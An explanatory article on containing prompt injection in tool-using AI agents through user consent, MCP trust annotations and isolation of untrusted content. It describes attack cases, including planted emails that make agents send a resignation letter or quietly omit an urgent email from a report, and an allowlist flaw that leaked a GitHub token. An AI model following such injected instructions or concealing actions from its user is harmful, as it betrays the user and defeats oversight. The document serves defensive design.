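# User consent and isolation for AI agents that read untrusted external data

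## How outside text can take over an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function the model can request by name, for example to search an inbox, open a web page, edit a file or send a message. Much of the text that tools return comes from strangers and can contain instructions. An agent may follow these as if its user had given them, a failure known as prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications that use language models. Asking the user for consent and isolating outside text from the agent's decisions are two ways to contain the problem without waiting for a model that is immune to it.

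### The agent loop

The client is the application that runs the agent. It sends text to the model, passes on the model's tool calls and shows prompts to the user. A server is a program that offers tools to a client, for example over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to models. The context is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which write files, send emails or run commands. For security, the more useful category is the consequential action, a tool call that changes something, spends something or sends data out. Most calls to execution tools are consequential, and so are some calls that seem only to read, because a request for a web page can carry private data to the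 page's owner in the URL.

Suppose a user has connected an agent to an inbox, a folder of private files and a tool that sends messages, and types "save a summary of this email". The loop then runs as follows:

1. The client places the request in the context, next to the operator's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, in this case one that opens the email.
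3. The client extracts the call from the model's output and executes it, often by passing it to a server.
4. The client appends the result, which is the full text of the email, to the context.
5. The model runs again on everything accumulated so far and writes the next call, which should save a summary to a file. The loop stops when the model answers the user without calling a tool.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle for agents built at Google DeepMind. Step 4 is the step that lets an outsider influence the agent. The email's writer has no account on the user's computer and no access to the client, but their text is now part of the input the model uses to choose its next call.

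Untrusted content is text returned by a tool that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Every report in a public bug tracker therefore counts, including the honest ones. Prompt injection here means instructions placed in untrusted content that the agent follows as if the user had given them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where people trick a model directly into producing something its maker forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Some researchers also apply the term to instructions that a hostile user types in.

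An inbox is a natural place to plant text meant to take over an agent, since anyone can send an email. The ChatGPT Atlas web browser has an agent that views pages, clicks and types as the user would, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply. While scanning the inbox, the agent came across a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

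An attack can change what an agent does without the user noticing. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message causes the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its report, so the user sees an ordinary inbox summary. Participants successfully attacked all 13 models. They had help that real attackers often lack, such as a view of the whole conversation up to the point of attack, so the results indicate that these attacks are possible, but not how often they happen.

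### Why the model cannot tell whose instructions it is reading

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never interpret them as a command. David C argues that language models have no place to enforce such a separation. A model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), in which "everything eventually gets glued together", as Willison puts it, and predicts the next one. It performs the same operation on the user's request and on a stranger's email.

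The client wraps each part of the context in tags that give its role, such as user, assistant or tool, and model makers train their models to prioritize the user's text over a tool's. These tags are hard to forge. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume in *SecPO* that a well-written formatting library will stop text in a tool result from breaking out of its assigned role. The client therefore has a record of which text came from a tool, and the problem lies in how the model handles that information.

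Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each passage in five different role tags in turn, and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave sentences in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were correct. The average was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, so the wrong tag made no difference to the average.

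The same thing happened with text that sounded like a user but sat inside tool tags, as in a prompt injection. In one model, the classifier gave such text an 87.6% probability of being the user's and a 9.3% probability of being a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a separate test supports a causal reading. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

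The general problem was already known. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) had proposed a formal measure of this separation and found that no model they tested scored high. Careful prompting and extra training either failed to help much or made the models less useful.

### The lethal trifecta

How much harm an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together allow theft:

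- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to send data out.

The agent in the example has all three. An email can contain an instruction to open a private file and forward its contents, and the agent has a tool for each step. Data can also leave without a messaging tool. Loading an image from a chosen address can send data to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

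Removing any one of the three prevents this particular theft, so it makes little sense to judge a tool's safety in isolation. A 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog gives the example of a tool named search_emails, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and the post concludes that risk is "a property of the session". It cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine, a combination that no single server's author had put together. One server can also supply a dangerous combination by itself. Willison describes an exploit of GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues filed by the public, read private code repositories and publish changes.

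Clients commonly ask users to approve a tool when they install it, before anyone knows which other tools it will run alongside. MCP servers can attach risk hints to their tools, but a hint on one tool does not describe the risk of combining it with others. The client therefore has to track what has happened in the session, especially whether untrusted content has entered the context. Once it has, the context is tainted, and whoever wrote that content may be steering any later tool call.

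The trifecta explains only data theft, but untrusted text can cause other kinds of harm. The resignation letter required no private data, only an email and a send button. An agent that can delete files can do damage without an outgoing channel. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a broader principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any consequential action.

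### Two tasks

Whether an agent can follow that principle depends on what the user asks it to do. Two requests to the same agent, which has access to an inbox, private files and a send tool, illustrate this.

Task A is "save a summary of this email". The request determines every action before the agent opens the email: read it, summarise it and write one file. The agent uses the email's text only as material for the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar task, "send today's schedule to my boss", in which the agent can fix its two calls and the recipient's address before it reads the calendar. An instruction planted in a calendar entry then cannot add a third call.

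Outside text can still corrupt the content that a tool call carries. Whoever wrote the entry could alter the body of the message that the boss receives, and the sender of an email could distort its summary. This is a current concern. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as their human users. If a saved summary repeats the planted instruction, and the agent later opens the file for another purpose, the instruction enters a new context looking like the user's own notes.

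Task B is "do the ten things listed in this email". The user has asked for actions without naming them, and the client cannot list the calls in advance because the items are in the email. To do the task, the agent has to follow instructions in untrusted content. Suppose nine of the items are room bookings and the tenth is to send a folder of contracts to an outside address. The tenth may be the reason the colleague wrote, or someone else may have inserted it. The agent cannot tell which from the wording, and the user, who may have delegated the email to avoid reading it, has in some sense authorised all ten.

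Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build a general argument on cases like this in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A defence that blocks all influence from outside text will ignore the approval even when it is genuine, while a rule that accepts such statements will accept false ones. They conclude, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this type without blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claim, so it fails if the agent can, for example, phone the department head. It is strongest where agents work quickly and alone. They accept that separating instructions from data is justified for simpler uses, which would include Task A.

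### Why filters and training are not a guarantee

Developers can try to stop an agent from following planted instructions in two ways. One is to filter incoming text, usually with a small model that looks for signs of an attack. The other is to train the main model on simulated attacks until it ignores them. Both work well against attacks that their designers have already seen.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Of four filters tested, three let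 through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues still considered filters worth having as one layer of defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Models have improved since. In the November 2026 tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 66 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had up to 320 tries at each. The tests were hard on the models because Google's protections outside the model were off and because the planted instructions called for harmless actions, which training to avoid harm does not help a model resist. When attackers were limited to 150 tries, three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. This comparison matters more than the headline figure because it suggests that a model that resists every attack this year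 may not resist next year's attackers.

Filters also cannot tell from an email alone what the user has authorised, and better training data will not change that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause, and one email in each pair falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. Two widely used filters told the emails in each pair apart about as well as guessing. Trained models have a similar gap for Task B, because Chen and colleagues, like others who train for robustness, define the problem to exclude cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data.

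Anthropic's coding agent did better in an evaluation the company commissioned in 2026, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, though Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing the problem solved. Such a result shows only that the testers failed, and an attacker can easily keep trying and needs to succeed only once. eWeek quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C advises designers to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit what the system around it can do.

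The client can impose such limits through consent or isolation. With consent, it pauses at a chosen point and continues only if the user agrees. It might pause before contacting an outside source, adding the returned text to the context, or taking a consequential action. With isolation, it keeps untrusted content away from the model that chooses the tool calls, or restricts which calls can follow, to prevent planted instructions from taking over those calls.

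## How a client can tell that a tool returned untrusted content

A client records which text came from a tool but usually has no record of who wrote it. A calendar tool, for example, returns the user's own entries and invitations from strangers in the same format, so a client that applies stricter rules to a tainted context needs a way to tell them apart. This information can come from a description that the server attaches to each tool, a label on each response, or a classification that the client's operator writes without the server's help. Of these, MCP has so far standardised only the tool descriptions.

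### The four MCP hints

Since March 2025, the MCP specification has let servers attach annotations to the tools they offer. Besides a display title, it defines four annotations, each a true-or-false value that it calls a hint.

| Hint | Default | Meaning when true | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | false | The tool does not modify its environment | Skip the confirmation prompt |
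| destructiveHint | true | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | false | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | true | The tool interacts with an open set of outside entities, such as websites | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no annotations as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

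Most of the hints help a client decide whether to make a call. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that openWorldHint matters just as much after the call, because the output might contain untrusted content. For example, before an agent opens a web page, the client might check that the address contains no private data. Afterwards, the client has to treat the context as tainted, even though opening the page changed nothing.

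openWorldHint combines two different risks, that a tool brings in untrusted text and that it can send data out. A tool that downloads a fixed news feed brings in strangers' text but gives the agent no way to send anything. A tool that posts to a public forum and returns a confirmation number can leak data but brings in almost nothing. A web search does both, and all three tools get the same value. To defend against the lethal trifecta, a client has to know which tools read outside text, which can send data out, and which read private data. No current hint covers access to private data. One suggestion is to add an egressHint, which would mark only the tools that can send data outside the system.

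The word "external" is also ambiguous. Depending on where a server runs, it can mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine. The blog's advice is to treat whatever counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. Server authors had annotated either all of their tools or none, which suggests that they decide once per server rather than tool by tool. The sample covered only servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Hosted servers seem to provide hints more often. Trofimov and Novikov (2026),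 in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the hints were widely used but too coarse for recovering from calls that fail or whose outcome is unclear.

A client that applies the cautious defaults to unannotated tools will treat most of their output as untrusted. This is safe, but it does little to distinguish dangerous sessions from ordinary ones. Clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

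### Who vouches for the hint

The server's author writes the hints and may be mistaken or lying. Nothing in the protocol prevents a tool marked readOnlyHint: true from deleting the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised this problem when the community reviewed the original proposal. He thought the hints would be very useful if a client could trust them, and wondered what a client could do with hints it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

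As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust hints by default. Each client can then choose how far to rely on them, depending on how familiar the server is. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), still requires clients to consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers.

A partial answer to Spahr-Summers's question is that a client can accept warnings from any server but accept reassurance only from servers it trusts. If a dishonest author marks a tool as destructive or open-world, a client that relies on the mark only becomes more careful. The dangerous values are the reassuring ones, such as `readOnlyHint: true` or `openWorldHint: false`. For the four existing hints, this approach amounts to Hosmer's rule, because a warning only repeats what the defaults already assume. The two would differ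 for a new hint whose absence reassures the client.

The blog post treats the title as harmless, since the worst outcome is a bad display name. Hosmer's caution seems more justified when a client shows the title in an approval prompt, because a tool titled "Save draft" that actually sends the message would mislead the person approving it.

The rule also depends on the client knowing which servers to trust. The blog post contrasts a company that runs its own servers behind a login with a person who installs a random server from the internet, and notes that most clients treat both alike, taking installation as the sign of trust.

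*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a stricter system for Enclawed, a security-focused platform for running agents. A server publishes a small signed document stating the level of sensitive data it is cleared to handle. Before the first tool call, the client checks the signature against a list of keys it already holds and confirms that the signer is authorized to vouch for that level. Even after admission, the agent may use only the tools the operator has listed. The client refuses any other call before it reaches the network, even if the server advertises the tool.

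Metere's main example is Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no such document, so Enclawed's own signed extension registers the server with a short list of permitted tools, including search_threads, which searches the user's email. Even if an operator is right to trust Google's server and permit this tool, the tool will still return messages written by strangers. Metere says that the system does not police the content that crosses an admitted connection. Trusting a server is a reason to believe its labels, but not the text it passes on.

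### Hard cases for a label on a tool

GitHub's MCP server has tools called `issue_read` and `pull_request_read`, which return bug reports, proposed code changes and the comments on them. These tools change nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is accurate, and a client that skips the prompt for read-only tools will fetch the comments without asking the user. Anyone with an account may have written those comments. The client can detect this risk only if it also acts on `openWorldHint` when the result arrives, but that hint is the same whether a comment comes from the project's lead developer or a new account.

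In December 2025, GitHub (2025) described a lockdown mode for public repositories that sorts content by whether its author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code. A request for an issue returns an error if its author lacks that access. In comments and reviews, the server removes contributions from people without access and returns the rest. An agent in this mode therefore cannot sort bug reports from the public, which is a common reason to connect one to GitHub. The filter also checks the account that posted the text, not the text itself, so a stranger's error log gets through if a developer with push access pastes it into a comment.

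An openWorldHint can be accurate without helping a client identify which tools return untrusted content. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for a sales-software company's MCP server, gives every tool `openWorldHint: true` because they all reach the company's backend. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it gives the same label to a tool that returns a sales prospect's own words and one that returns only the customer's settings. A client that treats the context as tainted after every open-world call would do so after any call to Outreach. The documentation also notes that most clients approve read-only calls automatically, so if a client ignores the hint, outside text can enter the context without any check. Signing the hints would not help, because they are already accurate.

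Search results are hard to label because one response can mix sources. A search of the user's mail might return a colleague's note next to a stranger's offer, and a single label on the tool has to reflect the least trusted item the tool could return. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, lets a tool label each item separately, and Microsoft recommends doing so when results differ in trust. The client can then show the model the colleague's note and hold back the offer. If the client places both items in the context, the context is tainted, however accurate the labels are. A single item can also have several authors, as when an email quotes earlier messages.

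Downloaded files are even harder to classify. A tool that reads local files seems to have a closed domain, so its author could reasonably set openWorldHint to false. But the file might be a stranger's PDF, and the tool receives only a path and some bytes. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues, with a file-reading tool that labels its output as private and trusted. That label is right for files the project's developers wrote, but wrong for a downloaded document saved among them.

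The saved email summary from Task A has the same problem, because in a later session it looks like any other local file. The client could store the label with the file, but this works only for files that pass through the client. It could also treat every file as untrusted unless there is evidence that the user wrote it, but much of a coding agent's own working material would then count as untrusted.

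### Labels on individual responses

A careful client has a use for both tool annotations and labels on responses. A server's author writes a tool's annotations before anyone knows what a particular call will return, but the client can read them when deciding whether to make the call. A label arrives with the response and can reflect who wrote the content, but by then it is too late to stop the call or withhold private data in its arguments.

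MCP results already have optional annotations, but in the July 2026 specification they cover only the intended audience, the priority and the time of last modification. The main attempt to add trust labels is SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations". (An SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal route for changing MCP.) Its authors, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, based it on gaps their companies found while running MCP in production. Under the proposal, a server could attach these marks to a response, or to single items within it:

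- openWorldHint, for content from outside sources;
- privateHint, for private data;
- sensitiveHint, with the levels low, medium and high;
- maliciousActivityHint, for signs of an attack;
- attribution, which records where the data came from.

The client would attach the marks to its later requests. Sensitivity can only rise during a session, and attributions accumulate. When true-or-false marks are combined, one true value makes the result true.

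Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, which the server marks as open-world. It then opens a contract marked private and highly sensitive. Next it checks a list of public holidays, which has low sensitivity, but the session's sensitivity level stays high. When the agent tries to send a message, the request carries the open-world and private marks, the high sensitivity level and a record of all three sources. The client can then apply a rule, for instance that private data must not go to an open-world tool. Because marks are added but never removed, a long session tends to end up with all of them, so such rules can get in the user's way more often.

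SEP-1913 would still rely on servers to write the labels, so a dishonest server author could mislabel a response as easily as a tool. The labels help when an honest server passes on text that strangers wrote, as in most attacks through inboxes, calendars and bug trackers. GitHub, for example, has no motive to hide that a comment came from an outsider, and the outsider cannot edit a label that GitHub's code sets outside the comment's text. The maliciousActivityHint deserves less weight because it amounts to a filter that the server runs, and its absence is weak evidence that the content is safe.

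Microsoft and GitHub have built response labels outside the specification. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that the labels go in _meta, a field that MCP provides for extra information and that clients can ignore if they don't recognise the contents. When a user switches the feature on, GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This is cruder than lockdown mode, because a lead developer's issue in a public repository counts as untrusted, while a customer's complaint pasted into a private one counts as trusted. Client support is also limited. GitHub's command-line coding agent can use the labels experimentally, with rules for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

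For servers that provide no labels, Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the client and its servers. Whoever configures it writes a short function for each tool that determines the label of the result. Because the server's author doesn't control the labels, this deals with dishonest labels more directly than SEP-1913 does, but it requires separate work for every tool. Microsoft also suggests a method that takes less work and infers labels from existing information, treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. Applied to Outreach, this method would mark every result that requires a login as both untrusted and private, so the client would be as cautious after a harmless lookup as after reading a stranger's message.

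Any such system also needs a rule for unlabelled tools. When Microsoft announced labels for its Agent Framework in May 2026, it wrote that a tool the developer forgot to label would count as trusted, and asked whether users would prefer a stricter default. The framework now treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, according to its documentation. Developers are likely to notice a forgotten label under this default because it causes an unnecessary block or prompt, whereas the earlier default would have left a gap that only an attacker might find.

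MCP has not adopted any form of response label. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up an MCP discussion group in April 2026, lists SEP-1913 as a draft, along with SEP-1984, a broader set of tool annotations, and SEP-1862, which would let a client ask about a specific call before making it. Three narrower ideas, unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint, were still proposals in March 2026. The charter leaves open whether responses should carry annotations at all, and the group can only make recommendations. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for its own kind of labels. The MCP project now generally releases new versions on the last Tuesday of March and September, so the next regular release that could include any of these changes is due on 30 March 2027.

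### Marking untrusted output on web pages

WebMCP, an experimental system that lets a website offer tools to an agent running in the user's browser, has a label for tools that return untrusted content. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that sites set this label, untrustedContentHint, on any tool that returns user-generated or externally sourced content. It also recommends setting consequentialHint on tools that do something significant, such as booking travel or transferring money, and readOnlyHint on tools that change nothing.

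Unlike openWorldHint, untrustedContentHint covers only the risk from incoming text. A shop could set it on the tool that returns customer reviews and leave it off the one that looks up prices. The hint applies to the whole tool, so the shop's own replies to reviews get the same mark as the reviews. A larger weakness is that a missing untrustedContentHint suggests that the content is safe, whereas a missing openWorldHint counts as a warning. A site owner can leave the hint out through carelessness or malice.

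Separate guidance for agent developers, also from Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends spotlighting marked output, which means setting the untrusted text apart and instructing the model to treat it as data. In the simple form, the client wraps the text in tags. This adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked area. In the stronger form, the client converts the text to Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker cannot then insert a working tag, but the text grows by about a third and the model has to decode it.

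Chrome has good reason to classify spotlighting as only a probabilistic safeguard. Role tags already mark tool output, but Ye and colleagues found that models can rely on a passage's style and ignore its tag. A label is more dependable when the client's code acts on it, for example by requiring confirmation for later calls, because the code applies that rule regardless of what the planted text says.

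A site's claims about its own tools need the same caution as an MCP server's. Chrome advises agent developers to assume that a WebMCP tool changes something unless its description or its readOnlyHint clearly states otherwise, which relies on the site being truthful. Under the stricter rules in the documentation for agent-browser, a tool for operating a browser, neither readOnlyHint nor untrustedContentHint can override the user's permissions or the host's rules on confirmation. Chrome's sample instruction to the model classifies everything that WebMCP returns as strictly untrusted, whether or not it is marked. An agent with that instruction doesn't need untrustedContentHint to determine what is untrusted, but the client can still use the hint to decide where a more resource-intensive check is worth running.

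## What the user can be asked to approve, and when

When a tool is known to return untrusted content, the client can ask the user for consent at three points in the agent loop. Request approval allows the agent to contact an outside source, before any text has arrived. Response approval allows the returned text into the context. Action approval allows one later tool call.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to read a public bug report and fix the bug. The client could ask for approval before it opens the page, before the model reads the text, and before the agent runs a command. The first prompt guards against leaking data in the request's address, the second against injected instructions reaching the model, and the third against the agent carrying them out.

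### Request approval

Asking the user to approve web requests guards against data leaks through URLs, which succeed as soon as the request reaches the server, even if the page doesn't exist. The Zed code editor added an approval prompt for this reason. In *Require confirmation for fetch tool (#36881)*, Irwin pointed out that an agent's conversation may contain private code or API keys, and that the easiest safeguard was to have the user check the URL before the model can fetch it.

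The user then has to recognise private data in an address. A password in plain text stands out, but an attacker can have the agent encode the data first, so that it resembles the long strings of random-looking characters in many ordinary addresses. When approving a request, the user also has little basis for judging what the page contains. The bug report may include an instruction that a stranger added this morning, even if it is on a site the user visits every day.

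Clients reduce these prompts by exempting some addresses, but the exemptions can fail. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, has a list of trusted domains that its agent can contact without asking. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a flaw in how the editor once checked that list. The editor compared the address with a text pattern instead of parsing it, so it accepted an example.com address that had ".github.com" later in it. The article demonstrates an attack that exploited this flaw and read the user's GitHub token, a credential for the user's account.

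A test version of the editor also stopped asking the user to approve URLs mentioned in the chat, according to Visual Studio Code's *November 2025 Insiders (version 1.107)* (2025). This makes sense when the user has chosen the page, but a user who pastes in a stranger's email may approve its links without meaning to. Willison (2025) had raised the same problem with a similar rule in a web-fetching tool for Anthropic's Claude models, noting that many applications put untrusted text in the same message as the user's own words.

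### Response approval

When the page arrives, the client can show it to the user and withhold it from the model until the user approves it. A user who notices an instruction that doesn't belong in a bug report can reject the page and keep it out of the model's context. This is the user's only chance to judge the text itself before it can influence the agent. Approval at this stage can't prevent a leak in the request, which has already been sent.

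False information is harder to catch than a planted instruction. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate kind of attack, such as a harmful software package or a false value in a payment. An invoice with the attacker's account number contains nothing that looks like an instruction to the agent, so a user looking for prompt injection could reasonably approve it.

Task B presents a different difficulty. Its email lists nine room bookings and one transfer of contracts to an outside address. The user expects the email to contain instructions, so they can't refuse it just for containing them. They have to judge each item, which is much of the work they wanted to delegate.

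### Action approval

With action approval, the user approves or rejects a specific action, such as running a command or sending a message. This can stop an injection that the user missed at both earlier points. In the ChatGPT Atlas demonstration, for example, a prompt showing the resignation letter and its recipient would have made the letter hard to mistake for an out-of-office reply.

Some harm involves no action that the user could be asked to approve. In the competition scenario where an agent hid an urgent email, a client could have asked the user before the agent marked the email as read, but not before it left the email out of its report, because that required no tool call. The user can also approve a call they wanted but overlook a change to its contents, such as one wrong figure in a long message to their boss.

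The approval prompt has to show what the tool will receive. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users to check the actual commands, paths, URLs and accounts, not only the agent's explanation. This matters most in a tainted context, where the attacker may have influenced the explanation too.

Users' options for handling a bad call also vary. Visual Studio Code's *Use tools with agents* lists two basic choices, Allow Once and Skip, for sessions that use the newer Copilot harness. The general and terminal prompts don't let users edit a call, so a user who spots a wrong recipient has to skip the call and tell the agent what to change. The older Local harness lets users edit some calls directly. Editing the call directly is safer when the context is tainted, because skipping it leaves the correction to a model that the attacker may still be steering.

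### VS Code's two-step design

A harness is the part of a client that assembles the context, provides the tools and runs the agent loop. VS Code supports several, and they ask for different kinds of consent. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes two steps for approving a web page in the Local harness. Request approval prevents the agent from sending data to an untrusted site, and response approval helps prevent prompt injection. Approving a request doesn't approve its response. A site on the trusted list needs no request approval, but its responses still need approval unless the user has separately turned that off.

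A user can also set the two steps separately for a group of addresses. For a company's public forum, they might let the agent send requests without asking, but choose to review every page that comes back. For a site whose content they control, they could skip both prompts.

Microsoft introduced response approval as "post-approval" on 12 November 2025. Visual Studio Code's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) describes it as a protection against potential prompt injection that lets the user review outside data before the chat session uses it. The feature covered the editor's web-fetching tool and any MCP tool that declares `openWorldHint`. If "declares" means the server must set the hint explicitly, the feature would miss many tools that bring in text written by strangers, since more than half of the tools in Afsar's sample had no annotations.

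In the Copilot harness, approving a URL lets the built-in web fetch contact the site, but no separate prompt asks the user to review the response before the model uses it, according to Visual Studio Code's security guide. The guide advises users to treat returned content as data and not as authorization for unrelated actions. Users can follow that advice when the next action prompt appears, but the model has already read the page by then.

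Microsoft has deprecated the Local harness and will remove it in February 2027. Visual Studio Code's *Choose an agent harness* recommends the Copilot harness for everyday work because it behaves consistently across GitHub's Copilot products and lets a session continue after the user closes the editor window. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) gives much the same reasons for the new architecture. None of these reasons concerns response approval, and Microsoft's guide does not explain why it is missing.

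One possible explanation is that a session running in the background would stall if someone had to read each page. But action prompts can also stall a session, and the Copilot harness kept those. The new architecture lets a user approve tool calls from another connected device, so users could presumably answer response prompts the same way. Unless Microsoft adds a response prompt by February, VS Code's built-in web fetch will still ask for approval before fetching a page but will no longer ask before the agent reads its contents.

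### Endorsement and the ten-item email

Response approval lets text into the context without making it trusted. In a client that tracks labels, the email from Task B would still taint the context after the user approved it, and the client would still ask before each consequential action. With endorsement, the user decides that the client should treat a piece of content as trusted from then on.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that can ask the user to endorse untrusted data. The client hides an untrusted email from the model that chooses the tool calls. If that model needs to read the email, it can first ask the user to endorse it. If the user agrees, the email's label changes from untrusted to trusted, and the model can read it without tainting the context. The model can also read the email without asking,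 but that taints the context, and each later consequential action then needs approval.

Their example is an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring one consequential action. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions. If the user endorses the email, the endorsement is the only prompt. The table compares the number of prompts under three designs for different numbers of actions after the reading.

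| Design | No actions | One action | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action approval only | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Response approval, then action approval | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Endorsement | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Endorsement saves prompts only when at least two consequential actions follow. If the user just wants to know what an email says, asking for an endorsement adds a prompt the user would not see if the email simply tainted the context. Prudentia therefore lets the model choose whether to ask for an endorsement, so the model has to predict how many actions it will need.

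One objection to endorsement is that a single mistake authorizes all ten actions. The user has to notice the transfer of the contracts in the body of an email, among nine harmless bookings, and if they miss it, the client won't prompt them again. Action approval would show the transfer in a separate prompt naming the folder and the outside address.

The label also applies to the whole text, not just the ten items. It covers any instruction the user skimmed past, and it leaves the context trusted for later steps. Under the policy Kolluri and colleagues use, a tool may send data out if the context is trusted or if every recipient already has permission to read the data. In a tainted context, the client would stop the contracts from going to an unauthorised outside address and ask the user. After an endorsement, the context counts as trusted, so the policy would allow the contracts to go to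 that address.

Kolluri and colleagues were more cautious about declassification, a related kind of consent in which the user lowers the confidentiality label on private data. They left it out because they thought the appropriateness of a disclosure depends heavily on the situation, so it is better to ask about each tool call. The same argument applies to the tenth item. A client could use endorsement for the room bookings and still require action approval for anything that sends private data to a new recipient, though the user would then see two prompts instead of one.

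The ten-to-one comparison assumes that the email is harmless. The main measure, HITL load, also counts prompts on tasks without an attack and assumes that the user approves each one. It therefore measures how much less the user has to do, but not how often people would endorse a malicious email. Users may not consider each of ten prompts carefully either, but wrongly approving one releases only one action.

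### How long consent lasts

Consent can cover one request, the rest of a session, or all future sessions. In Copilot sessions with manual permissions, the default for terminal commands, web fetches and file access is Allow Once. The user can extend an approval in time, and Visual Studio Code also lets them choose what it covers:

- For a command, it can cover the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build`, which also allows other arguments after the prefix.
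- For a web fetch, it covers one host, but not that host's subdomains or the unencrypted version of the site.
- For a file, it can cover that file or a folder, which may be the whole code repository. Reading and editing need separate approvals.

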